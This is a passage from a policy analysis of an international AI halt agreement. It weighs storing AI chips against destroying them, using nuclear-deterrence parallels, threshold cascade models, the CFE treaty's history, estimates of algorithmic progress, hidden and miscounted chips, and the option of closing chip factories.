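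States could avoid some of this exposure. The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz proposed burying the facilities for rebuilding nuclear weapons deep underground and spreading them over many sites. States could do the same with chip stores, and dispersal would make an attack much harder. But Ford objects that a state has to protect the whole system it needs to rearm, and this applies strongly to chips. Ten million H100s, at 700 watts each, would draw seven gigawatts, about as much as seven large nuclear reactors produce. Newer chips need less power for the same work, but no state could easily hide or bury the power stations and lines to run them.

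Stored chips have one large advantage over virtual nuclear arsenals, because nuclear weapons would still exist to deter attacks on them. In Schelling's disarmed world, the victim of a first strike might have nothing to strike back with. Under an AI halt agreement, the United States and China would keep their nuclear forces, so either would risk nuclear war by bombing the other's chip stores. This should make an open attack unlikely. Nuclear deterrence gives less protection against sabotage, such as a fire set by an insider or a cyberattack on the power grid, because the victim might not be sure who was responsible. States without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally would have even less protection.

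Both the MIRI draft and *AI 2040: Plan A* treat chips' vulnerability to attack as a deterrent to breakouts. But the same vulnerability allows a state that breaks out to attack its rivals' chips first. Because either the United States or China might violate the agreement, stored chips cannot be made vulnerable only to the state enforcing it.

### How much a short lead is worth

Unlike a rebuilt warhead, which is dangerous at once, a restarted chip has to run for some time before it poses a threat. In the illustration with two equal states, B restarts its chips three months before A has a dangerous model. This delay removes the most alarming part of Schelling's scenario, in which the first state to finish a few weapons can immediately use them to stop everyone else.

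The comparison with nuclear weapons becomes less favourable once A has a dangerous model. A nuclear rival that can rebuild enough warheads to retaliate after an attack has recovered most of what it lost by starting late, and the leader gains little from having twice as many. Nobody knows whether AI has an equivalent. A model one month behind might protect its owner against the leading one, or it might be useless.

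Whether stored stocks deter a breakout depends partly on how fast AI is improving at the time. Suppose that A and B follow the same path, with B always one month behind, and that capability is measured on some simple scale. If capability doubles every year, A is only about 6 percent ahead. If AI systems help to build their successors and capability doubles every month, A is twice as capable as B, and if it doubles every week, A is about 20 times as capable. The faster AI improves, the more A can do with its one-month lead, and larger stored stocks would make this worse by speeding up the improvement.

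A could also use its lead for a limited gain, as in Waltz's example of the seized city. It might restart its chips for a few months, train one better model, then return the chips to storage and offer to restore the agreement. Inspectors could seal the chips again, but A's engineers would keep what they had learned, and A might keep a copy of the model. The other states would have to accept A's gain or begin a full race over it.

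States also might not carry out a threat to restart. A state that rebuilds nuclear weapons to face a nuclear-armed rival may make itself safer. But if the main danger of superintelligence is that nobody can control it, a second state racing to build it increases the danger for everyone, including itself. B's threat to restart is most credible if B fears domination by A more than losing control of its own AI. The threat deters A most if A fears a reckless race, and less if A expects to win or thinks the danger is exaggerated.

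### False alarms

Ford warns that states would need regular exercises to keep their virtual arsenals credible, and that in a tense period a rival might mistake an exercise for a real breakout. The owners of stored chips would also want to test them, replace failed parts and check that their data centres still worked. An agreement could require them to announce this work in advance and let inspectors watch.

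Schelling described two ways to keep preparations from alarming an enemy in a crisis. They could be impossible to notice, or so visible that the enemy could tell when none were under way. The second way suits chips well, because cameras and seals in each store could show B every day that A's chips were still there and switched off. B could then easily check a rumour of a restart, as long as A left the monitoring equipment working.

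Mistakes would also be easier to correct. If B restarts because of a false alarm, it can switch its chips off again before it has trained anything dangerous. It could respond in stages, first moving chips to data centres and training only later. If training a dangerous model took three months of computing after a restart, B could take a week to investigate, but if A could train one in two weeks, B might lose its chance to respond by taking that long.

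Because a partial restart is reversible, governments may be too willing to try one. In a dispute over Taiwan, for example, China or the United States might unpack some of its chips as a warning, expecting to put them back later. The other side could not be sure that this was only a warning, so it would have reason to unpack its own, and both sides would soon be restarting in earnest.

### When moving first pays

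A simple calculation with invented values illustrates these considerations. Suppose a government values a continued halt at 60, a race that nobody wins at 20, winning the race at 100 and losing it at 0. Let *p* be the chance that the first state to break out gains a decisive advantage before its rival can respond. Let *q* be the chance that the rival will break out if this government waits.

Breaking out is worth 100*p* + 20(1 − *p*), because the government either wins or ends up in a race that nobody wins. Waiting is worth 60(1 − *q*) + 20*q*(1 − *p*), because the halt either continues or the rival moves first. A government certain that its rival will keep the agreement gains by breaking out only if *p* is above 50 percent. That threshold falls to about 35 percent if the government sees a 25 percent chance that the rival will break out, and to about 22 percent if it sees a 50 percent chance.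 Fear that the rival will break out can therefore lead a government to do so first, even though it would much rather keep the halt.

Stored stocks reduce *p* if rivals can restart promptly and their chips survive, but they may increase *q*, since each government knows that the other could restart within weeks. Destroying chips makes a sudden restart less likely and so may reduce *q*, but it can increase *p* if one side has hidden chips or much better factories.

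Schell and Schelling in effect disagreed about *p*. Schell thought that a state threatened by rearmament could restore the balance by rearming too, while Schelling thought that the first few weapons might decide the outcome before that state could rearm. For chips, stored stocks on every side discourage a breakout if rivals can recover most of the first mover's advantage by responding, but otherwise they give each government a reason to restart before the others do.

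## How one restart can set off others

A halt agreement would probably have many members, and they would react to a breakout in different ways. Some might restart their chips as soon as one other state did, while others might wait until most of the rest had restarted. How far a cascade spreads depends on how many other restarts each member would wait for.

### Thresholds

The standard way to analyse such chains comes from sociology. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) assigns each member of a group a threshold, which is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. Once that many have acted, the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person.

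Granovetter's main example is a crowd of 100 people in a square. One person will riot unprompted, another will riot once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to someone who waits for the other 99. The first person breaks a window, and eventually all 100 riot. Granovetter then replaces the person who needed to see one rioter with someone who needs to see two. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. Newspapers would describe a radical mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

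In general, if a share r of the group is already acting, the share acting at the next step is F(r), where F(x) is the share of the group with thresholds of x or less. The chain stops when F(r) equals r.

Suppose five states have signed a halt agreement and State A breaks out.

| Thresholds of B, C, D and E | States that restart |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | All five |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | A only |
| 1, 3, 4, 5 | A and B |
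| 1, 3, 3, 4 | A and B |

With thresholds of 1, 2, 3 and 4, each restart leads the next state to restart. If every threshold rises by one, no state follows A. If B has chip factories and keeps its threshold of 1 while the others rise, only A and B restart. Raising C's threshold alone has the same effect, because the remaining states would restart only after C did.

Granovetter warns against inferring people's dispositions from what a group does. An agreement that survived one breakout might therefore have come close to total collapse without its members knowing it.

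Governments are also less consistent than the model assumes. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small gaps between thresholds, and so more predictable. This weakens an agreement that depends on such a gap. With thresholds of 1, 3, 3 and 4, an early restart by C would lead D and E to restart too. If C had a one in ten chance each month of restarting early, it would have a 28 percent chance of holding out for a year.

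Counting states is also a simplification. The United States had about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while all countries other than the United States and China had fewer than 4 million combined. China might ignore restarts by three small states but respond immediately to an American one. A more realistic threshold would be a certain amount of computing power held by unfriendly states.

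The speed of the chain also matters. If each state takes a month to respond to the one before it, E restarts in month 4. With 10 million stored chips, A would have a dangerous model by then. If the members had destroyed their surplus, A's factories would not deliver any chips until month 6, so all five governments could decide to rebuild and still have time to change their minds before any of them had a new chip.

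### Does destruction raise or lower thresholds?

Destroying chips makes it slower and more expensive for a state to follow another in restarting, which should raise the threshold for doing so. A government with stored chips pays to move and power them and can put them back if it changes its mind, while one that has destroyed its chips has to buy new ones. Ten million chips would cost more than $300 billion at the 2025 prices in the MIRI draft, about $31,000 each. A state without chip factories might not find a seller.

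The opposing argument is that a state that needs many months to rebuild can't wait for proof. This is partly right. As the earlier illustration showed, waiting a month delays B by a month whether its chips were stored or destroyed, but after destruction B has weaker evidence when it must decide. A broken seal on a warehouse is hard to explain away, while the first signs of a factory build-up are orders for machinery, new staff and extra shifts, all of which could be innocent. B may then have to choose between acting on a suspicion and falling behind. If it acts when nobody has restarted, its threshold is in effect zero, and B itself starts the chain.

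A country with stored chips can afford to wait before restarting them mainly when its rival is slower. Suppose A's declared chips stay sealed but A runs a million hidden ones. A would take 30 months to reach the danger level, while B could get there from storage in four, so B could spend two years investigating before it had to restart. Schelling argued similarly in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that if both sides' nuclear weapons could survive an attack, neither would need to react quickly to what might be a false alarm. But if A unseals 10 million declared chips, B would not have those two years to investigate.

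Destroying chips probably raises the threshold for restarting for most states and lowers it for the few with chip factories. The chain of restarts would then most likely stop at two states. In 2026 those would be China and the United States, which relies on Taiwan's factories. The cascade would be shorter but would still include the two states with the most computing power.

### Allies and states without chips

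Allies might share a stock of chips, or one might rely on the other's. Ford describes a disagreement over the same idea for nuclear weapons. Drell and Jeanloz thought that states unable to rebuild weapons could rely on the protection of an ally that could, and that this arrangement would be "plausible and effective." Waltz thought that a promise to rebuild weapons for another state's sake would convince nobody. Many people had doubted America's promises to its allies even when it had thousands of warheads.

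If the promise is believable, it raises the ally's threshold, because the ally doesn't need its own chips. But an alliance can also let a cascade continue past a gap between thresholds. If B's threshold is 1 and those of C, D and E are 3, 4 and 5, A's breakout alone brings in only B. But if D is A's ally and restarts with it, there are two restarts on the first day. B's restart makes three, which is enough for C to follow, so four of the five states restart.

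A state with neither AI chips nor factories to make them has nothing to restart, but it can still affect states that do. It might offer one side electricity and sites for data centres, join an embargo, or help inspectors establish what happened. It would also have reason to seek a protector once the agreement began to fail. Far more states would have neither chips nor factories if chips were destroyed rather than stored.

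### False alarms and precautions

A cascade can begin without a breakout. B might restart because of a false report about A. Or B might unseal some chips as a precaution, and C might mistake this for a restart.

Schelling analysed this kind of mistake in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). In his example, a man goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

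Schelling asked whether fears like these could build on each other even if both sides were rational. In his first model, each side scores 1 if neither attacks, 0.5 if it attacks by surprise, −0.5 if the other surprises it, and 0 if both attack. Each side also has some chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake, and both sides know these chances. If the chance is below 50 percent on each side, both do better to hold back, and fear adds nothing to the original risk. If it rises above 50 percent for one side, war is certain, because the other attacks in self-defence and the first, foreseeing this, attacks too.

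In a second model, each side can adjust its warning system, and fear builds gradually. A more sensitive system misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms. When one side makes its system more sensitive, it becomes more likely to attack by mistake, so the other side tends to make its own system more sensitive too. These adjustments settle down if each side responds only weakly to the other, but keep growing if the responses are strong enough.

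Having more states can make each one more likely to restart by mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that each state starts with a 5 percent chance a year of doing so, and that nervousness about the others adds a fifth of each other state's chance to its own. With *n* states, each one's chance settles at 5/(1 − 0.2(*n* − 1)) percent, which is about 6 percent for two states and 25 percent for five. With six, the chance keeps rising until a restart is certain.

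Schelling noted that any two states could still gain by agreeing to react more slowly, though they would gain less if they also had to worry about other states. Such an agreement is hard to enforce because a system's sensitivity depends partly on how long leaders will wait to be sure, which no inspector can check. He suggested working on things that both sides can observe, and even paying for the other side's warning system. He compared this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. By the same reasoning, a rich member of a halt agreement might pay for the cameras and seals that let a poorer one watch its chips.

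A third state might also cause a false alarm on purpose. Schelling credits Arthur Lee Burns with the idea that a mischievous party could provoke a war between two others through an act when it was unclear who had committed it. With stored chips, cutting the link between the cameras in A's warehouse and the inspectors in B might be enough.

Precautions are harder to deal with because something really has happened. Suppose B hears a rumour that A has restarted and moves a tenth of its chips to data centres, without training anything. C, whose threshold is 2, counts A because of the rumour and B because it can see the trucks, so it restarts. D and E follow. A has done nothing, but three rivals are now running their chips and a fourth has taken some out of storage. A could then restart in response, even though the original rumour was false.

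To prevent this, an agreement would need to help states tell a precaution from a restart. It could limit how many chips a state may take out of storage and for how long, and set how much notice the state must give. European governments once wrote similar rules for tanks.

### The treaty on conventional forces in Europe

Twenty-two states from NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in November 1990, partly to remove the ability to launch a surprise attack. The treaty required states to destroy some weapons and allowed them to store others. According to the text in the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993), each bloc could have 20,000 tanks, with no more than 16,500 in active units. A bloc that held the maximum therefore had to keep at least 3,500 tanks in storage, along with 2,700 armoured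 vehicles and 3,000 artillery pieces. The treaty also limited aircraft and helicopters but did not require any to be stored.

States had 40 months to dispose of anything above the ceilings, and they had to finish a quarter of the work within 16 months and 60 percent within 28. They could destroy a tank, convert it to civilian use, put it on display or use it for target practice. By May 1996 they had disposed of more than 58,000 items, according to a history of the treaty's inspections published by the Federation of American Scientists.

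Much less equipment had to be stored than was disposed of. In November 1995, the eastern states declared 19,061 tanks, 28,764 armoured vehicles and 18,455 artillery pieces, according to figures reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. They had to keep at least 5,480 of these in storage to stay within the limits on equipment in active units. That was about one for every ten items that the two blocs had disposed of. NATO's totals were already below the limits for active units, so it didn't have to store anything.

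The rules for the stores were strict:

- Each site had a continuous fence with no more than three gates, and no firing range or training area.
- A state that wanted to remove equipment had to give all the others 42 days' notice, and say where it was going and why.
- Each bloc could have no more than 550 tanks, 1,000 armoured vehicles and 300 artillery pieces out at once.
- The equipment had to be back within 42 days, unless it was being rebuilt in a factory.

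States could take out up to ten items of each type per site for maintenance without giving notice. Equipment stored anywhere else counted as active.

These rules would suit chips fairly well. The artillery limit was a tenth of the largest required store. A state that removed a tenth of its 10 million stored chips for 42 days could do about 1.4 million chip-months of computing, less than 5 percent of the 30 million in the earlier illustrations. Other states could see that a removal within the rules was too small to be a breakout. The agreement would also need a yearly limit, because otherwise a state could remove another tenth every six weeks. And if a dangerous model needed only 3 million chip-months, one removal would provide almost half of the computing required.

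The treaty had a gap that a chip agreement might repeat. It covered only the territory from the Atlantic to the Urals, and the Soviet Union moved more than 57,000 pieces of equipment east of the Urals, according to the Federation of American Scientists. That is nearly as many as all the treaty's members together had disposed of by 1996. Russia later promised to destroy equipment there. A state could similarly send its chips to a country outside a halt agreement before the count began.

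Exemptions caused trouble too. Equipment awaiting export didn't count towards the limits. Belarus put almost 300 tanks in this category in 1996, then swapped almost 150 of them for tanks in active units, according to the Arms Control Association.

The ceilings applied to whole blocs, so allies could divide the allowance among themselves. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States met its limits partly by passing equipment to others, and it destroyed 639 surplus M-47 tanks. The M-47 dated from the early 1950s. States destroying AI chips would also choose their oldest, so an agreement should set its targets in computing power rather than numbers of chips.

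### How the treaty broke down

Russia gave notice in July 2007 that it would suspend the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty, and did so that December. It stopped supplying data and refused all inspections, though it said it did not expect to exceed the limits. The United States and its allies rejected Russia's legal grounds but were still observing the treaty in late 2010, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Compliance with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2011). In November 2011, they stopped giving Russia their data and accepting its inspectors, but continued to apply the treaty among themselves.

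Russia ended its remaining participation in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 2015. Vladimir Putin signed a law renouncing the treaty in May 2023, and the withdrawal took effect on November 7, according to the Kyiv Independent's *NATO suspends European Conventional Armed Forces Treaty after Russia's withdrawal* (2023). NATO announced the same day that its members would also suspend the treaty, because observing it while Russia did not "would be unsustainable". The United States began its suspension on December 7. The Turkish Foreign Ministry's *Press Release Regarding the Russian Federation's Decision to Withdraw* (2023) dated the erosion of European security arrangements mainly to 2007.

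The other members therefore took about four years to make a limited response to Russia's suspension and almost sixteen to suspend the treaty themselves. Stored equipment doesn't seem to have sped up anyone's reaction. NATO withheld information and then suspended its obligations, and neither step required taking tanks out of storage. When Russia sent more forces into Georgia in 2008, much of the equipment apparently came from two units already based in the region. After 2022, Russia refurbished many old tanks from its depots, but it needed them to replace losses in Ukraine.

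One member, Azerbaijan, did exceed its limits. In 2010 it declared over 160 tanks and about 140 artillery pieces too many, and the State Department notes that the excess had grown. But Azerbaijan had been over its limits since January 2007, before Russia gave notice, and it cited its conflict with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh, so it was responding to Armenia rather than to Russia.

This record shows that governments with stored weapons won't necessarily rush to use them when a rival leaves an agreement. But it is weak evidence about AI chips, because few members wanted more tanks. Economic and strategic pressures drove many of the cuts, and NATO later counted fewer than 25,000 tanks where the treaty allowed 40,000. Russia also couldn't gain a decisive lead just by refusing inspections. A government that thought its rival was months away from superintelligence would be unlikely to wait four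 years.

### Wildfire proliferation

Nuclear strategists have worried about much faster chains. Ford discusses one that Brad Roberts called "wildfire" proliferation. If the great powers gave up their weapons but stayed ready to rebuild them, other states might prepare to build their own as a precaution. Each state's preparations would give its neighbours another reason to prepare, until many countries could arm quickly. One country's decision to rearm might then lead the others to arm too.

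The same fear could prevent the first response. Peter Wilson, whom Ford also cites, asked which American president would resume making nuclear weapons if many other countries would immediately do the same. In the five-state example, B might tolerate A's breakout if it expected its own restart to lead C, D and E to restart too. B's reluctance would help to contain a breakout, but it would also make B's threat to restart less credible, and A might count on that.

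History gives the wildfire theory limited support. By the mid-1990s, perhaps 40 states had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons, and 22 possessed or controlled separated plutonium. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Japan could build them. After North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in 2006, the US secretary of state hurried to Tokyo to confirm America's commitment to defend Japan, and Japan's foreign minister then said that his government was "absolutely not considering" nuclear weapons.

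India and Pakistan are the best example of a fast reaction. In 1993, the CIA director said that both could assemble nuclear weapons within a very short time. India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan tested its own 17 days after India's first test. Like a state with stored chips, Pakistan had done most of the work in advance and could respond almost at once. But even in this case, no third state followed.

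The historical record may make cascades look less likely than they would be under a halt agreement. Japan could rely on an ally that already had nuclear weapons, whereas a state without chips would have to rely on an ally that had only promised to unseal its chips. But far fewer countries can make advanced AI chips than could build a nuclear weapon, so if the members had destroyed their surplus chips, most would have no quick way to join a cascade.

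## What carries over when an agreement is rebuilt and broken again

Governments may restore a halt agreement after it collapses, but each keeps some of what it built or learned during the race. This affects how fast a second breakout would go.

### What survives a collapse

Declared chips survive only if the members stored them. A state that stored 10 million chips still has them when the race ends, along with any its factories have made since, and they all go back into the warehouses. If it had destroyed the 10 million instead, it would have only the new chips to give up, and destroying those too would return its declared stock to zero.

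Chip factories may have more capacity after the race than before it, since a state with no stored chips would have put money and engineers into production.

A government can't give up its knowledge of an algorithm, and it might keep a copy of a model it had promised to delete. A surviving copy can help train later models, which reduces the computing they need. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that learned by imitating a larger one called BERT. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities, and its training took about 3 percent of the computing. Imitation alone won't give a state a better model than the best one it already has, but it lets the state train one nearly as good on a small cluster.

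Much of the rest is knowledge in people's heads. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the computing they need to reach the same capability. Improvements shared across the industry cut the requirement only 7.5-fold over the period studied. A state that kept its best engineers together through the halt might therefore need far less computing than a rival whose engineers had moved to other work.

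Both sides also learn about inspections. A state that broke out once knows which sites the inspectors visited and how long its rivals took to react. The inspectors return with serial numbers and purchase records. They may also have a list of sites they had missed, because powering hidden chips for an open race may reveal where they are, although chips left switched off stay secret.

### The two-state illustration, continued

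Suppose States A and B, from the earlier illustration, race for a year after A's first breakout and then renew the agreement. After the six-month delay, each state's factories add 3 million chips. By the time A breaks out again, better algorithms have cut the danger level eightfold, from 30 million chip-months to 3.75 million. Each state also hides 2 percent of its chips before each count and keeps the chips it hid earlier. The third column repeats these steps. All the numbers are invented.

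| Illustration | First breakout | Second breakout | Third breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger level, in chip-months | 30 million | 3.75 million | 0.47 million |
| Stored chips in each state | 10 million | 13 million | 16 million |
| A arrives, from storage | Month 4 | Month 1.3 | Month 1.0 |
| A arrives, after destruction | Month 17 | Month 9.9 | Month 7.4 |
| A's hidden chips | 200,000 | 260,000 | 320,000 |
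| Time needed by hidden chips alone | 150 months | 14 months | 1.5 months |

The rows for storage and destruction leave out the hidden chips.

Better algorithms account for most of the time A saves on its second breakout. If the danger level had stayed at 30 million chip-months, the extra 3 million stored chips would have brought A's second arrival forward only from month 4 to month 3.3. With the lower danger level, A needs a month to install and power its 13 million chips, then only nine days of computing. If A's engineers halved the setup time because they had done the job before, A would arrive in less than a month.

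State B, which takes a month to respond, would restart its stored chips only nine days before A had a dangerous model. If the chips had been destroyed instead, B would still have almost nine months left after responding. Destruction's advantage over storage has shrunk from 13 months in the first round to about eight and a half. In relative terms it has grown, because A now takes nearly eight times as long after destruction as it would from storage, up from about four times.

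The table makes storage look better than it is in one respect. With 10 million chips to restart, A could have reached the first danger level in month 4, so the states would get through a year of racing only if they held back from the largest training runs. After destruction, A would have done 9 million chip-months of computing by the end of the year, less than a third of what it needed to reach that level. Destruction therefore makes a second agreement more likely.

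### How fast the danger level could fall

An eightfold fall takes almost two years at the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite in the MIRI draft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of about ninefold a year among the models with the best algorithms.

Aaron Scher, the MIRI draft's lead author, soon concluded threefold was too low. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher looked for the models that had reached each level of capability with the least computing so far. Between 2023 and 2025, the computing needed to reach a given level fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year, depending on how Scher combined the results. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80 percent chance the true figure lies between twofold and 200-fold.

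| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing needed | Time for an eightfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 3-fold | 23 months |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | 14 to 36 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 9-fold | 11 months |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 11 months |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 20-fold | 8 months |

An eightfold fall over a year of racing plus a halt of a year or more is therefore well within the published range, and may be too small. But the evidence is thin, because developers rarely publish how much computing they used, so each estimate is based on a few models. A critic of Scher's method pointed out that it gave rates from about 1.2-fold to almost 20,000-fold a year for different levels of capability, though the critic agreed that threefold was too low.

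Scher also measured how quickly developers catch up with a capability that somebody has already reached. Catching up may be faster than progress towards a new capability. It is the right comparison if a state came close to a dangerous model in the first race. If nobody did, the danger level might fall more slowly.

Algorithmic progress could also slow during a halt. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the measured gains came from a few changes that help large training runs much more than small ones. The largest was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which modern language models use. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* applies the same findings to a case where training runs stop growing. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold as training runs grew, but it would have risen only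 155-fold if they had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven, and an eightfold gain would have taken more than three years. Even that slower rate depends almost entirely on the switch to the transformer.

These results come from small experiments. Epoch AI notes that the largest used about 10^18 FLOP, and that the conclusions about leading models extrapolate from there by five orders of magnitude. Better data may also explain much of the progress, and nobody knows how far gains from data depend on scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers under a long-term limit on computing might also shift to developing algorithms that make ever better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

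If large gains do need large runs, much of the eightfold fall would come during the year of racing, when developers could try their ideas at full scale. Ideas developed during the halt might also suddenly become more valuable. Forethought gives the example of an algorithm that saves two thirds of the computing in today's training runs but 99 percent in much larger ones. A state with 13 million stored chips could apply such an algorithm at full scale within weeks of restarting, while one that had destroyed its chips would have to wait for its factories to produce new ones.

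How openly AI research is shared also affects what carries over. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* would make all AI research public. This would help governments see what developers are doing, but it would also help secret projects. One of the plan's authors estimates that about 38 percent of all progress in capabilities would reach such projects under this rule, compared with 7 percent under strict secrecy. If the agreement collapsed, no secrecy rule would recover the research that had already spread.

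### Why the old terms no longer fit

If the states brought the old text back into force unchanged, the second agreement would be weaker than the first. After an eightfold improvement, two chips could do the work of the 16 that the MIRI draft allows to go undeclared. The draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.25 × 10^23 to rule out the same models.

Inspectors would also have more to watch. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that if training a model took 10,000 H100s in 2022, it would take about 1,000 in 2024. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that limits on computing would probably become unworkable if progress continued until a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. The research on large training runs is somewhat reassuring, because algorithms that work best at scale help less on 16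 chips in an office. Forethought therefore expects a firm cap on training runs to hold up better than the threefold estimate implies, and sees less need to ban research while the cap is in force.

Limits on removing stored chips would also have to tighten, because taking out a tenth of the stock for 42 days would now provide almost half of the computing needed for a dangerous model.

A later halt may also do less good. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a single laboratory that pauses while its supply of computing keeps growing. An initial 12-month pause adds 0.028 to the model's measure of accumulated risk during the pause, but reduces it by 0.201 later because the laboratory passes through the following stages more quickly. A pause after about the 13th month raises the total risk because the laboratory then holds a more dangerous AI model. The result assumes that the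 risk of each advance rises only in proportion to its speed. If faster advances were disproportionately dangerous, even the early pause might not help. States that renew an agreement after a race would be pausing late, so they would need to use the time for work such as safety research.

### Hidden chips and counting errors

Critics can argue that destroying chips makes hidden ones more valuable, and this objection is much stronger in the second round. The 200,000 chips that A first hid would have needed more than 12 years to train a dangerous model on their own. The 260,000 hidden chips it has by the second round need 14 months, so A may be able to train the model in secret, without breaking out, while inspectors count sealed or destroyed chips elsewhere.

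If B stored its own chips, it could discover A's project as late as the 13th month and still catch up. If B destroyed them, it would have to start rebuilding its stock before the middle of the fifth month.

Hidden chips also help in an open breakout. After the other chips are destroyed, hidden ones would bring A's second arrival forward from month 9.9 to month 8.5 and, if B had hidden none, increase A's lead over B from one month to about two and a half. If the other chips were stored instead, the hidden ones would save A less than a day.

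Counting errors have the same effect, since a chip that inspectors miss by accident is as useful as one its owner hid. A reply to Greenblatt's proposal gave the example of a deal that calls for a 90 percent cut. If the count misses 5 percent of a country's chips, the country will keep about 15 percent of its stock instead of 10.

If states destroy a share *c* of the chips they know about, and a share *m* of all chips is uncounted, then 1 − *c*(1 − *m*) of the total stock survives. With 5 percent uncounted, a 50 percent cut leaves 52.5 percent of the stock, only slightly more than the states intended. A 99 percent cut leaves almost 6 percent, about six times as much as they intended.

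Greenblatt thinks intelligence agencies could probably count the other side's chips to within 5 percent, because companies keep ordinary business records and have so far had little reason to hide their chips. One reason for doubt, raised in the reply, is that two estimates of Huawei's 2025 output, from Bloomberg and the research firm SemiAnalysis, differed by 50 percent. China might also distrust American manufacturers' figures, and the United States might distrust China's. Forecasts of Huawei's production also vary widely. Somala and Bye expect it to make about 1.5 million chips in 2026, while SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that it could make "millions" in a single year before memory shortages held it back.

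Smuggled chips are harder still to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the number in China in two ways. Court cases and press reports about chips leaving legitimate suppliers implied about 530,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and evidence from Chinese resellers implied about 700,000. The result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that becomes known, and Epoch AI considered anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. Its combined estimate is about a third of all computing power in China.

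*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At 700 watts each, that would be about 2 million H100s, though part of the power may go to other equipment, and newer chips do more work per watt. The paper also found that the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending there. Much of the difference arises because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it went first, which might be Malaysia. Inspectors could not determine how many chips China has from trade statistics alone.

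Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* reports a more hopeful estimate from the AI Futures Project: governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, partly by following manufacturers' sales records. The missing 1.5 percent is close to the 2 percent in the illustration. But sales records for smuggled chips list the wrong country, so the missing share could be higher in China. Each race would also add new chips for governments to track down, and the owners would know by then that inspectors might return.

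Hidden chips have their own weaknesses. Training on 260,000 H100s would take about 180 megawatts, excluding cooling, and intelligence agencies can easily find a data centre less than half that size. A could split the chips among 260 sites of 1,000 each, which agencies might miss, but it would then have to link the sites for a single training run.

### Closing the factories

Destroying chips works better if nobody can replace them. In an online exchange about *AI 2040*, a reader asked why governments willing to adopt such an ambitious plan couldn't dismantle the whole chip supply chain. The reader proposed destroying many of the existing chips, the factories, the most advanced lithography machines and the equipment for building those machines, and dispersing the engineers so that their shared knowledge faded. The reader argued that governments would then only have to watch for new factories,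 which would be easier than policing research.

This proposal addresses a common objection to halt agreements, that they will eventually fail and the race will resume at full speed. Without factories, a year of open racing would add no chips, so neither the declared nor the hidden stock could grow between agreements.

One of the plan's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about secret projects. In Plan A's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents in early 2029, so a secret project with 100,000 could achieve little. If everyone else had given up their chips, the same project might matter a great deal. The author imagined talks on restarting AI dragging on until 2040 while the project's algorithms improved tenfold or a hundredfold. If the danger level is 30 million chip-months, 100,000 chips would take 25 years to reach it with the original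 algorithms, two and a half years after a tenfold improvement, and three months after a hundredfold one. The author did not think it was obvious which plan would be better.

The two-state illustration gives each of them some support. Suppose both states destroyed their chips and closed their factories before the first breakout, and that reopening a factory takes three years instead of six months.

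| Second breakout, after destruction | A arrives | B arrives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories open, nothing hidden | Month 9.9 | Month 10.9 | 1 month |
| Factories open, A hid 260,000 chips | Month 8.5 | Month 10.9 | 2.4 months |
| Factories closed, nothing hidden | Month 39.9 | Month 40.9 | 1 month |
| Factories closed, A hid 200,000 chips | Month 18.8 | Month 40.9 | 22 months |

Closing the factories gives B more time to respond in every case. But if A has hidden chips, B faces a gap of almost two years instead of a few months. In the first breakout, when algorithms were worse, the same 200,000 hidden chips would have given A a lead of less than three months. The case for closing factories is therefore strongest early on, but it remains strong only if the agreement also slows research or exposes most of the hidden chips.

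Governments might not keep their chip factories closed for long. Advanced factories also make processors for phones, cars and armies, so governments would have to stop this non-AI production too or allow some of it to continue under inspection. After an agreement collapses, a government might reopen a plant and then refuse to close it again.

### Does the threat of collapse still deter?

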